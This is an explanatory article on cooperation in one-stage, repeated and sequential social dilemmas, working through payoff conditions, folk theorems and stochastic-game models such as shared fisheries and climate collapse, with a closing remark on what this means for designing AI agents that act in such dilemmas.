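# Cooperation in one-stage and sequential social dilemmas, and what the difference means for AI design

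## One-stage, repeated and sequential social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all would do better if all cooperated. For example, each fishing crew on a shared lake earns more by taking a bigger catch, but if every crew does so, the fish stock collapses. Farmers who have to maintain a shared irrigation canal face the same conflict, and so do countries that would each rather let the others cut pollution.

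Economists, biologists and psychologists have mostly studied social dilemmas using a small model in which two players each choose once between two actions. Most real dilemmas last longer. Fishing crews, for example, work for years, and what they catch this season changes what there is to catch in the next. Researchers who train several AI agents in one simulated world have therefore turned to a larger model that includes such changes. How well findings about cooperation from the small model apply to the larger one matters in practice as well as in theory, because AI agents increasingly act for people, or alongside them, in these longer dilemmas.

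### One choice, one table

In the one-stage model each of two players picks "cooperate" or "defect" without knowing what the other picks. Four payoffs cover everything that can happen. Both players receive R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a table as a social dilemma when the payoffs meet four conditions:

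1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a cooperator prefers a cooperating partner to a defecting one.
3. 2R > T + S: two cooperators earn more between them than a pair in which one exploits the other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. The first inequality is *greed*: exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with one. The second is *fear*: defecting against a defector pays more than being exploited.

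The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 it looks like this, the row player's payoff standing first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but if both defect, they earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

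*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" for the payoff difference T − R and "fear" for P − S, with no claim about what players feel. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) has only fear, because nobody gains by cheating a cooperator but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) has only greed, because exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff and mutual defection gives the lowest. The distinction is useful because greed and fear call for different remedies. For instance, a fine on exploiters reduces greed, while insurance for the lone cooperator reduces fear.

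### The same table again and again

In a repeated matrix game, the players face the same payoff table in every round. Because they can remember earlier rounds, their strategies can depend on history, such as by responding to a defection in a later round. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last action after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. Groups whose members all use such strategies can sustain cooperation despite the short-run gain from defecting.

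In a repeated game, however, players' decisions may change from one round to the next, but the feasible payoffs remain constant (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023, *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*). Two players who have defected fifty times in a row still face the same possible payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 in round fifty-one. This may be a close enough approximation of a conversation between rivals, but it is a very poor one for a lake, where past use affects what people can gain later.

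### When actions change the game

The lake can be modelled as a stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. AI researchers usually call it a Markov game.

A stochastic game has a set of *states*, which are possible conditions of the environment, such as how many fish are left in a lake. At each step, every player takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The rewards and the probabilities of moving to each new state depend on the current state and everybody's actions. In many versions, the players see only part of the state. For example, a crew knows what is in its own nets but not what is in the lake.

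A *policy* is a rule that says what a player does in each situation that the player can observe, possibly with some randomness. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted sum. Write $r_0$ for a player's reward at the first step, $r_1$ for the reward one step later, and so on. Once every player's policy is fixed, the long-term value to that player of starting in state $s$ is

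$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now if γ = 0.99, but less than 0.003 per cent if γ = 0.9. If γ = 0, only the present step matters.

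One-stage and repeated dilemmas are special cases of stochastic games. A repeated matrix game is a stochastic game with a single state, and a one-stage dilemma is a single round of a repeated matrix game.

An invented example shows how much the state can matter. Two crews share a lake, and in any season with fish in it their payoffs are the 3, 0, 4 and 1 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means restraint and defecting means overfishing. Compare two policies, "always restrain" and "always overfish", with a discount factor of 0.9. If the lake refills every year whatever the crews do, this is a repeated matrix game, and every payoff is ten times as large as in a single season. But suppose the stock collapses permanently after any season in which either crew overfishes. A crew that overfishes then gets its 4 or 1 once, and nothing in later seasons.

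| | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One season | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Many seasons, lake always refills | 30 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Many seasons, overfishing destroys the stock | 30 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row there is no greed, because 4 is far below 30. There is still fear, because a restrained crew next to an overfishing one gets 0 and would have got 1 by overfishing too. So the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma within each season but a Stag Hunt over the crews' whole careers. This depends on how much the crews care about later seasons. With a discount factor of 0.2, mutual restraint is worth only 3.75, less than the 4 from a single season of overfishing, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. On the lake that always refills, these two policies form a Prisoner's Dilemma at any discount factor below 1, because discounting multiplies all four payoffs by the same factor.

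### What makes a stochastic game a social dilemma

Leibo and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a definition. They take a stochastic game, a set of policies that count as cooperative and a separate set that count as defecting. They pick one policy from each set and work out the long-term values when both players cooperate, when both defect, and when one cooperates and the other defects. These four values correspond to R, P, S and T. The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if it has states from which the values meet the same conditions as in the one-stage case. Except in very simple games, researchers can't calculate these values by hand, so they fix the policies, run many simulations and average the results. The averages form a two-by-two table called the empirical payoff matrix.

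Leibo and colleagues think a sequential dilemma differs from a matrix game even when its payoffs can be summarized in a small table, and they name five features of real dilemmas that the matrix game ignores. Real dilemmas take time. Cooperation and defection describe whole policies rather than single acts (lowering a net into the water is neither). Cooperativeness can come in degrees. Players decide only roughly at the same moment, so one can see what the other is starting to do and respond. They also decide with partial information about the world and about one another.

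Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, concede that older tools, such as repeated play or a continuous range of actions, can capture some of this. They rank another feature highest, which is that a player in a complex environment has to learn an entire policy to carry out a choice to cooperate, and how that learning goes affects the result. A two-by-two table cannot represent this learning, which is one reason the same change in surroundings can affect two games differently even when they have the same empirical payoff matrix.

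The definition has weaknesses too. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so the analyst has to set thresholds. In Leibo and colleagues' example of aggressiveness, policies below one threshold count as cooperative, policies above another count as defecting, and policies in between belong to neither set. Whether a game qualifies therefore depends partly on the chosen thresholds, a problem that never arises with a matrix game. The definition also assumes that the players are in interchangeable positions, as Du and colleagues point out. It would need further work to cover a farmer upstream and a farmer downstream.

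### More than two players

With many players a payoff table becomes unmanageable. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replace it with two curves. Let $R_c(\ell)$ be the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that contains ℓ of them, and $R_d(\ell)$ the average payoff of the defectors in the same group. A Schelling diagram shows what one more player would get, given that ℓ of the others cooperate: $R_c(\ell+1)$ by cooperating and $R_d(\ell)$ by defecting. In a group of N players the conditions for a sequential social dilemma then become:

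- $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$: everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- $R_c(N) > R_c(1)$: a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors.
- Fear, greed or both. There is fear if $R_d(\ell) > R_c(\ell+1)$ when few others cooperate, and greed if the same inequality holds when many others do.

With N = 2, these conditions reduce to the two-player inequalities, except that 2R > T + S has no counterpart. The conditions differ slightly in the original papers. Hughes and colleagues write $R_c(0)$ in the second condition, which taken literally is the average payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024) restate it with one cooperator in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, a survey of cooperation research. For fear and greed, Hughes and colleagues print the same number in both terms, but the version above follows their diagram instead. Mu and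 colleagues also swap the labels "fear" and "greed".

Hughes and colleagues applied the definition to two five-player games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples are left nearby, and a patch with no apples left never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. To draw the curves, the researchers needed agents that reliably cooperated or defected, so they changed the rules. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperators by barring them from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. The curves met the conditions in both games.

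Both games are also what Hughes and colleagues call *intertemporal*, meaning that over a short enough horizon, a defecting policy earns the most whatever the rest of the group does. So is the lake with the fragile stock, since overfishing earns the most within a single season. Not all sequential social dilemmas are intertemporal, and Leibo and colleagues' own game Gathering is arguably an exception. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. Firing takes up a step and earns nothing in itself, and any benefit comes later, so a player who looked only one or two steps ahead would have little reason to fire. Short-sightedness therefore causes defection in many sequential dilemmas, but not in all of them.

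### Terms with more than one meaning

Much of the literature contrasts "normal-form" with "sequential" dilemmas. This contrast makes sense only in the narrower usage that Mu and colleagues adopt, in which a normal-form social dilemma is a game where both players choose once, at the same time, between cooperating and defecting. In standard game theory, any finite game, however long, can be written in normal form, as a table whose rows and columns stand for complete strategies. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma played twice, for example, a complete strategy names an action for the first round and one for the second round after each of the four possible first-round outcomes. That makes five binary choices, so each player has 2⁵ = 32 strategies and the table has 32 rows and 32 columns. With three rounds, there are 21 binary choices and over two million strategies per player.

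"Sequential" is also used inconsistently. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the term to matrix games that the same players repeat indefinitely. The state in these games consists of the two players' previous actions, not a condition of the environment, and the payoffs stay the same. Leibo and colleagues distinguish repeated matrix games from sequential social dilemmas, which they require to have more than one environment state. In their usage, a result about an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is not yet a result about a sequential social dilemma.

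The phrase "sequential Prisoner's Dilemma" can also mean a single round in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. With the payoffs above, a selfish second mover still defects, getting 4 instead of 3 if the first player cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the first player defected. This game differs from the one-stage version only in the order of moves, and it has no shared resource, like the lake, that the players can ruin.

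### The claim about people and AI

Mu and colleagues say that the conditions for maintaining cooperation differ between normal-form and sequential dilemmas, so a theory of cooperation has to treat the two separately. They also say that people often behave differently when a decision stretches over many steps than when they choose once. From this they infer that it will be hard to build AI systems that nudge people towards cooperation by avoiding myopia and attending to longer-term benefits. They attribute the difficulty to a feedback loop between behaviour and environment. Cooperation can produce a peaceful or well-stocked environment that brings benefits later, but the pull of immediate profit works against it, and the environment keeps shaping how people behave.

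These broad claims have little support. Mu and colleagues cite one study for the difference in conditions, by Kleshnina and colleagues, but that study compares stochastic games in which players can see the state with the same games in which they cannot. For the difference in behaviour, they cite *Melioration as Rational Choice* by Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013). Melioration means choosing a smaller immediate gain over a larger long-term one, which Sims and colleagues say both people and pigeons tend to do. Mu and colleagues give no separate citation for their conclusion about AI.

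## Theory: when cooperation is an equilibrium

We can use game theory to check directly the claim that cooperation needs different conditions in sequential dilemmas than in one-stage ones, because in small games we can work out exactly when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

### One round

In the one-stage Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium, and patience makes no difference, because nothing comes later.

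Learning programs can seem to break this rule. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of simple programs in the *donation game*, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma used in most of the work below. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Each program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and otherwise picks at random. With b = 2 and c = 1, two programs that start with optimistic estimates and pick at random less than about 29 per cent of the time can settle into cooperating more than half the time, even though each would earn more by defecting. Above about 29 per cent, only mutual defection is stable. Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to too little exploration. Cooperation in a simulation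 is therefore weak evidence that cooperating is in each agent's interest.

### Many rounds with the same payoffs

On the lake that always refills, "always restrain" and "always overfish" formed a Prisoner's Dilemma at any discount factor below 1. That is true only while the crews have no other policies to choose from. Suppose both crews play *grim trigger* instead, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round. A player who defects earns T once and P in every round after that. With discount factor γ, cooperating is worth at least as much if

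$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \ge T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

For the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. A defector gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so even fairly impatient players do better by cooperating. The threat is also credible, because once one player has switched to permanent defection, the other would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating.

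Grim trigger does badly when players make mistakes, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) considers players who make a mistake once in a thousand moves, in a game that lasts a thousand rounds on average. Grim-trigger players got only a third of the payoff that full cooperation would have given them.

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers better from mistakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. After a mistake, two such players both defect once and then both cooperate again. But a strategy that returns to cooperation so quickly is easier to exploit, so it needs a larger benefit or more patience. In the donation game, the formula above gives grim trigger a minimum γ of c/b. For their learning programs, Geng and colleagues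 derive a threshold of c/(b − c) for win-stay, lose-shift. Since γ cannot exceed 1, the benefit of cooperation must then be at least twice its cost. Tit-for-tat is not stable in their model. A program that faces it learns to cooperate unconditionally if γ is above c/b and to defect unconditionally if γ is below.

This assumes that neither player knows which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

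### Folk theorems

Grim trigger is one example of a more general result, the folk theorem, which concerns infinitely repeated games with patient enough players. Any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together is the outcome of some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than they could secure against opponents trying to minimize their payoff. In the example table, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation at 3 each qualifies. So does an arrangement in which one crew always shows restraint and the other overfishes every second season, which averages 1.5 for the first crew and 3.5 for the second. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too, however patient the players are.

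Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the result to games with a changing state. He concluded that very patient players face much the same range of possibilities as in games with a fixed state, even though a changing state gives them many more ways to deviate. The extension holds only under certain conditions. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, proved a version for players who see only public signals of one another's actions. They assume that no single player can lock the game into some of its states, so the others can always ensure that today's state has little effect on the distant future. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, studied players who move very often while the state changes at a fixed, slower rate. This is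 closer to the situation of crews who fish a lake every day while its stock changes over years.

Without such conditions, the result can fail completely. In a three-state example from Hilbe and colleagues, two players start in a donation game and stay there as long as both do the same thing. If one defects while the other cooperates, the game moves permanently to a state where the defector gets b in every round and the other player gets −c, whatever they do. Mutual cooperation earns each player b − c per round, while defecting first earns b per round forever. No later punishment is possible, so more patience doesn't help. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, although patient players could cooperate in an ordinary repeated game with the same starting payoffs.

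Cooperation fails in the three-state game because the permanent change rewards the player who caused it. Irreversibility alone doesn't prevent cooperation. On the lake with the fragile stock, one crew can also cause permanent ruin, but mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the crews are patient enough, because the ruin also hurts the crew that caused it. Something like the three-state game may apply to a country or company that expects to gain a lasting lead by breaking an agreement first.

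Where a folk theorem applies, full cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can lopsided bargains and nearly everything in between. The theorem doesn't explain how players would arrive at one rather than another, so it gives no reason to expect cooperation. Predicting the outcome requires a model of how people or programs come to adopt their strategies.

### When defection makes the game worse

A changing environment can alter the condition for cooperation even when players have unlimited patience. Kleshnina and colleagues study two players who meet forever without discounting, so only the average payoff per round counts. In each round the players are in a good state or a bad one. Both states are donation games, in which a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 1.8 in the good state or 1.3 in the bad one. Mutual cooperation therefore earns each player 0.8 in the good state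 and 0.3 in the bad one.

In the game called *timeout with conditional return*, the players stay in the good state only while both cooperate. They return from the bad state after any round in which at least one of them cooperates. Suppose both play win-stay, lose-shift and one of them defects once. The table compares the defector's payoffs until full cooperation is back with the payoffs if the good state lasts forever.

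| Round | Nobody defects | One defection, game never changes | One defection, conditional return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

If the game never changes, the episode ends after two rounds, and the defector gets 1.8 instead of the 1.6 from cooperating in both. The defector therefore gains by doing this repeatedly. With conditional return, the players reconcile in the bad state, so the third round yields 0.3 instead of 0.8. The defector's total over three rounds is then 2.1, compared with 2.4 from cooperating throughout.

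The same sums with letters give the general conditions. In the unchanging game, two rounds of cooperation must be worth at least one successful defection, so 2(b₁ − c) ≥ b₁, or

$$b_1 \ge 2c$$

With conditional return, three rounds of cooperation in the good state must be worth at least b₁ + 0 + (b₂ − c), which simplifies to

$$2b_1 - b_2 \ge 2c$$

The second condition is easier to meet because b₁ is larger than b₂. Here 2b₁ − b₂ is 2.3, which is above 2, while b₁ alone is only 1.8. The benefit in the bad state is lower still, at 1.3. Players can therefore sustain cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift when they move between the two games, even though the strategy would fail if either game lasted forever.

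### Which changes help and which hurt

Hilbe and colleagues give a more general condition, for games in which the next state depends only on the players' latest actions. Let q₂ be the probability that the good state follows mutual cooperation, and q₀ the probability that it follows mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift is then an equilibrium if

$$(2q_2 - q_0)\,b_1 + (1 - 2q_2 + q_0)\,b_2 \ge 2c$$

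The state that follows a one-sided defection doesn't affect the condition, because both players defect in the next round and earn nothing in either state. If the players' actions determine the next state with certainty, four cases remain. The last column uses the values from the paper's main example, b₁ = 2, b₂ = 1.2 and c = 1, so the left side must be at least 2.

| After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | Condition | Left side |
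|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | Bad state | 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c | 2.8 |
| Good state | Good state | b₁ ≥ 2c | 2.0 |
| Bad state | Bad state | b₂ ≥ 2c | 1.2 |
| Bad state | Good state | 2b₂ − b₁ ≥ 2c | 0.4 |

The bottom row is worse for cooperation than playing either game forever. A fishery might come close to this if a subsidy pays crews only after the stock has fallen, because the crews would then get money by all overfishing that they would not get by all holding back.

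To find out which strategies players would settle on, Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which everyone plays everyone else. Each player's strategy depends only on the current state and the previous round. Occasionally, a player compares payoffs with another player, and the higher the other's payoff, the more likely the player is to copy the other's strategy. Players also sometimes try a random new strategy. When any defection led to the bad state and mutual cooperation led back to the good one, the population moved quickly to almost full cooperation. When players played only one of the two games, there was little cooperation. This result compares repeated and stochastic games directly, and it supports Mu and colleagues' claim better than the study they cite. The good game alone is exactly at the threshold in the table, so it also illustrates how an equilibrium can exist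 without a population reaching it.

The two-state game has eight versions if the players' actions determine the next state with certainty. In six of them, the simulated players spent most of their time in the good state, but they cooperated often in only two of those six. In the other four, mutual defection itself leads to the good state, so time spent there was not evidence of cooperation.

Speed matters as well. In a further set of simulations, four players could each pay 1 into a pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally if everyone had paid in the round before. The versions differed in what happened to this factor after somebody defected:

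| Effect of defection on the factor | Cooperation rate | Average payoff (maximum 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 1 after any defection | 90% | 0.54 |
| Falls in steps, by 0.15 for each defector | 77% | 0.46 |
| Falls to 1 only if all four defect | 68% | 0.40 |
| Stays at 1.6 | 15% | 0.09 |

The players earned least where the pot was always at its most productive. When defection can't degrade the resource, the only deterrent left is the risk that others will stop cooperating. Many real resources are closer to the third row than the first, since they seem fine for a long time under heavy use and then fail, so the theory's best case is somewhat unrepresentative. In a version where the good state returned only with some probability after mutual cooperation, average payoffs were highest when that probability was intermediate.

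### Knowing the state

A player who can see the state has every strategy available to a player who can't, and can also respond to the state, so one might expect seeing it to help cooperation. Kleshnina and colleagues tested this with a similar imitation process, comparing populations in which everyone sees the state with populations in which nobody does.

In the plain *timeout* game, whether players cooperated depended on whether they could see the state. Any defection leads to the bad state, but the good state returns after one round whatever the players do. Ordinary win-stay, lose-shift players defect and earn nothing in that round, so the temporarily lower benefit of cooperation does not affect them. The condition is again b₁ ≥ 2c, and with a benefit of 1.8, players who could not see the state mostly defected.

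Players who could see which state they were in found a better strategy. In the good state they cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and in the bad state only after mutual defection. Against this strategy, a player who defects once in the good state earns 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.3 over four rounds, a total of 2.1, compared with 3.2 for cooperating throughout. Defecting is more tempting in the bad state, when the partner returns to cooperation, and it brings no gain only if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c, the same condition as before. When this condition held, the population cooperated consistently.

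With conditional return, the result reversed. Both populations cooperated a good deal, but the one that could not see the state cooperated more. Win-stay, lose-shift sustains cooperation in this game even when players don't know the state. Players who see the state have 256 possible strategies instead of 16, and some of the extra ones differ from win-stay, lose-shift only in situations that rarely arise. These variants do about equally well, so they can spread by chance, and defectors can then exploit some of them.

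The two games differ only in the transition after mutual defection in the bad state. To see which result is more typical, Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 two-state games in which the next state follows with certainty. When payoffs had almost no influence on whom players copied, information made no difference in 32 games, raised cooperation in 16 and lowered it in 16. When payoffs mattered more, information made no difference in 21 games and raised cooperation in a clear majority of the rest. Ignorance brought a sizeable advantage in only two games, and only for some parameter values. Information also helped in most of the 192 families of games with one chance transition, and in most of 46,656 games with chance transitions throughout.

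Those totals count every possible game equally, but some of the exceptions are natural cases. One is an environment that gets worse after any defection and recovers only slowly under joint cooperation. With a 20 per cent chance of recovery per round, players who could not see the state used win-stay, lose-shift almost all the time. Players who could see it often adopted a variant that keeps defecting in the bad state even after mutual cooperation, which let defectors spread. The researchers found no simple rule that predicts when seeing the state will hurt cooperation.

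### Cooperation without retaliation

In every equilibrium so far, players respond to what others did. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019), each player instead always cooperates or always defects. The players sit on a network, and when one dies, its neighbours compete to fill the place with their own offspring. Neighbours with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to succeed. If the game never changes and everyone has k neighbours, cooperators have the advantage when b/c > k, meaning that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

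For a well-connected network this is a very demanding rule. With 100 neighbours, a cooperative act must bring a hundred times what it costs. Su and colleagues then let each pair of neighbours have a game of its own, which is the better one only after both have cooperated. The rule becomes

$$\frac{b_1}{c} > k - \frac{k-1}{2}\cdot\frac{b_1-b_2}{c}$$

If the cost is 1 and the two games differ in benefit by just 1, the threshold falls from 100 to 50.5. It rises to 150.5 if mutual cooperation leads to the worse game and one-sided defection to the better one, and to 101 if both lead to the worse game.

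As in the two-player models, mutual cooperation has to lead to a favorable game. But here the game that follows one-sided defection matters a great deal, while the game that follows mutual defection has a negligible effect, the opposite of the pattern for win-stay, lose-shift. This is because an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating with a defector, so the pair stays in one-sided defection, whereas two win-stay, lose-shift players leave it after one round. A designer would therefore need to know how people respond to being exploited before choosing which outcome to penalize.

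*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the analysis to networks whose members differ in their positions and in the games they play. It concludes that game transitions can help cooperation in some social settings and harm it in others.

Geng and colleagues obtained cooperation without retaliation from learning agents. In their two-state donation game, any defection leads to the bad state and mutual cooperation keeps or restores the good one. They found that "cooperate in both states" is stable if

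$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b_1 - b_2}$$

A *Markov strategy* depends only on the current state, not on what others did before. A player who defects once against a partner who keeps cooperating saves c now, but receives b₂ instead of b₁ one step later. In an ordinary repeated game, no cooperative Markov strategy is stable, because a defector loses nothing later if the partner always cooperates. Experiments are needed to determine how much people rely on Markov strategies.

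Unconditional cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the states differ a lot. With Kleshnina and colleagues' benefits of 1.8 and 1.3, a defector saves 1 and loses only 0.5 from a worse state, so unconditional cooperation fails however patient the players are, and some retaliation is needed. With the benefits of 5 and 2 in Geng and colleagues' simulations, a discount factor above 1/3 is enough, and agents that began as defectors learned to cooperate.

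Larger groups make this harder, because each member has less influence on the state they share. Geng and colleagues also modelled groups in which each defector adds to the risk of falling into the bad state and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. If contributions are multiplied by 2.8 in the good state and 1.2 in the bad one, even very patient agents can sustain unconditional cooperation only in groups of up to four. To sustain cooperation, fifty crews sharing a lake would need a much larger difference between the good and bad states, or some way of responding to individual crews.

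### What the models leave out

Most of these results come from games with two states, while a real fish stock can take any value and may depend on weather, migration and what happened several years ago. The players in these games also occupy identical positions and choose between two acts already labelled "cooperate" and "defect". Kleshnina and colleagues found that small changes to the transitions could reverse their results even in this simple setting, so a particular threshold may not hold in a more complex one.

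Most of the models also let players recall at most one round, except for the folk theorems, which allow strategies of any complexity. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) instead introduces players who update beliefs rather than react mechanically to the last move, but it still uses a pair of games with different benefits.

The assumption about how players choose strategies matters more for questions about foresight. Players in the evolutionary models copy whoever has done better instead of planning ahead, but the payoffs they compare are averages over the entire game, usually without discounting. These averages already include the effects of a ruined environment, so nobody has to foresee them. A fishing crew that looks at its neighbour's income this season has no such average. When Hilbe and colleagues tested players who counted only the current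 round in one of their three-state games, cooperation did not evolve under any of the four kinds of feedback they tried.

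## Theory: how much patience cooperation needs

A crew that cares only about this season's income has no reason to avoid overfishing the lake. How much it must care about later seasons before it will stop overfishing depends on what overfishing does to the lake, how soon the damage comes and how long it lasts.

### When the environment does the punishing

In an invented example, two crews fish the same lake. While the lake is healthy, each crew gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If one or both crews overfish, the lake has a 50% chance of becoming barren, and while it is barren both crews get 0 whatever they do. Both crews show restraint whenever the lake is healthy, regardless of what the other did before.

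A crew that breaks this rule once gains 4 − 3 = 1. If a failure starts in the next round and lasts one round, the crew has an even chance of losing the 3 it would have earned then. The rule is therefore an equilibrium if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\gamma \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If the lake stays barren for three rounds, the condition becomes 1.5(γ + γ² + γ³) ≥ 1, and a discount factor of about 0.42 is enough. If the lake fails for only one round, but four rounds after the overfishing instead of one round after, the expected loss shrinks to 1.5γ⁴, so the crews need a discount factor of about 0.90.

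| Failure begins | Failure lasts | Smallest discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Next round | 1 round | 0.67 |
| Next round | 3 rounds | 0.42 |
| Next round | Forever | 0.40 |
| Four rounds later | 1 round | 0.90 |

Neither crew ever retaliates. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed payoffs, such unconditional cooperation is never an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Here the risk that the lake will fail deters defection, though less strongly than a partner's retaliation can. Even with a 50% chance of permanent failure, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.40, while grim trigger requires only 1/3 with the same payoffs.

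Patience alone doesn't guarantee cooperation in this example. If overfishing had less than a one-in-three chance of causing a one-round failure, the expected loss would be below 1 at any discount factor, and the crews would overfish however much they cared about the future. Mutual overfishing is also always an equilibrium. A crew that holds back while its rival overfishes gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't make the lake any safer, because one overfisher already puts it at full risk.

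The goods players build up can matter in the same way as those they destroy. In *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics*, cooperators produce a good that decays over time. Slower decay lets more of the good accumulate, which can turn some Prisoner's Dilemmas into Stag Hunts even if no cooperator becomes more productive. Faster decay can do the reverse.

### From tragedy to comedy

Environmental collapse may take decades to arrive and last far longer than three rounds. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) modelled this as a stochastic game in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, and Barfuss works through a two-actor version in the university lecture *Dynamic Interactions*.

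Each year, each actor can pay 5 into a pot, which grows by a factor of 1.2 before the two share it equally. If both pay, they earn 1 each. If only one pays, that actor loses 2 and the free-rider earns 3. If neither pays, both get 0. The actors face this Prisoner's Dilemma as long as the environment is prosperous. The environment never collapses while both cooperate, but it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year if one defects and a 2 per cent chance if both do. In every year of collapse, both actors receive the same bad payoff m. A collapsed environment has a 0.01 per cent chance of recovering each year, so a collapse lasts 10,000 years on average. Barfuss bases these numbers on estimates that business as usual leaves about 50 years to avert a collapse, and that the Earth could then stay in a bad state for millennia.

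The actors respond only to the state of the environment. They can't reciprocate or make agreements. Suppose one of them considers defecting while the other cooperates. Barfuss's condition for cooperation to pay can be rearranged as

$$\text{gain this year} \le \Delta q \times \text{loss per year of collapse} \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Here Δq is how much the defector raises the chance of collapse, and p is the yearly chance of recovery. The fraction is the expected length of the collapse in years, with later years discounted.

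If m = −5, a lone defector can expect 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 5 = 2.92 this year instead of 1, a gain of 1.92. Defection also raises the risk of collapse by one percentage point, and each later year of collapse lowers the payoff by 6, from 1 to −5. The expected loss is therefore 0.06 for each discounted year, so the collapse must last at least 1.92/0.06 = 32 discounted years to deter the defector. It does so if the discount factor is above about 0.970.

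That removes greed but not fear. An actor whose partner defects anyway can only delay a collapse that will probably come, so restraint is worth less and beats defecting only when the discount factor is above about 0.995. With m = −5, the game is a tragedy below 0.970, because each actor does better by defecting. Between 0.970 and 0.995 it is a coordination game like the Stag Hunt, where each actor does better by matching the other. Above 0.995 it is what Barfuss calls a comedy, because each actor does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

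Barfuss's formulas also show how the thresholds move with the severity, speed and length of the collapse:

| Average time to collapse if both defect | Average length of collapse | Payoff m in collapse | No greed above | No fear above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10,000 years | −2 | 0.985 | Never |
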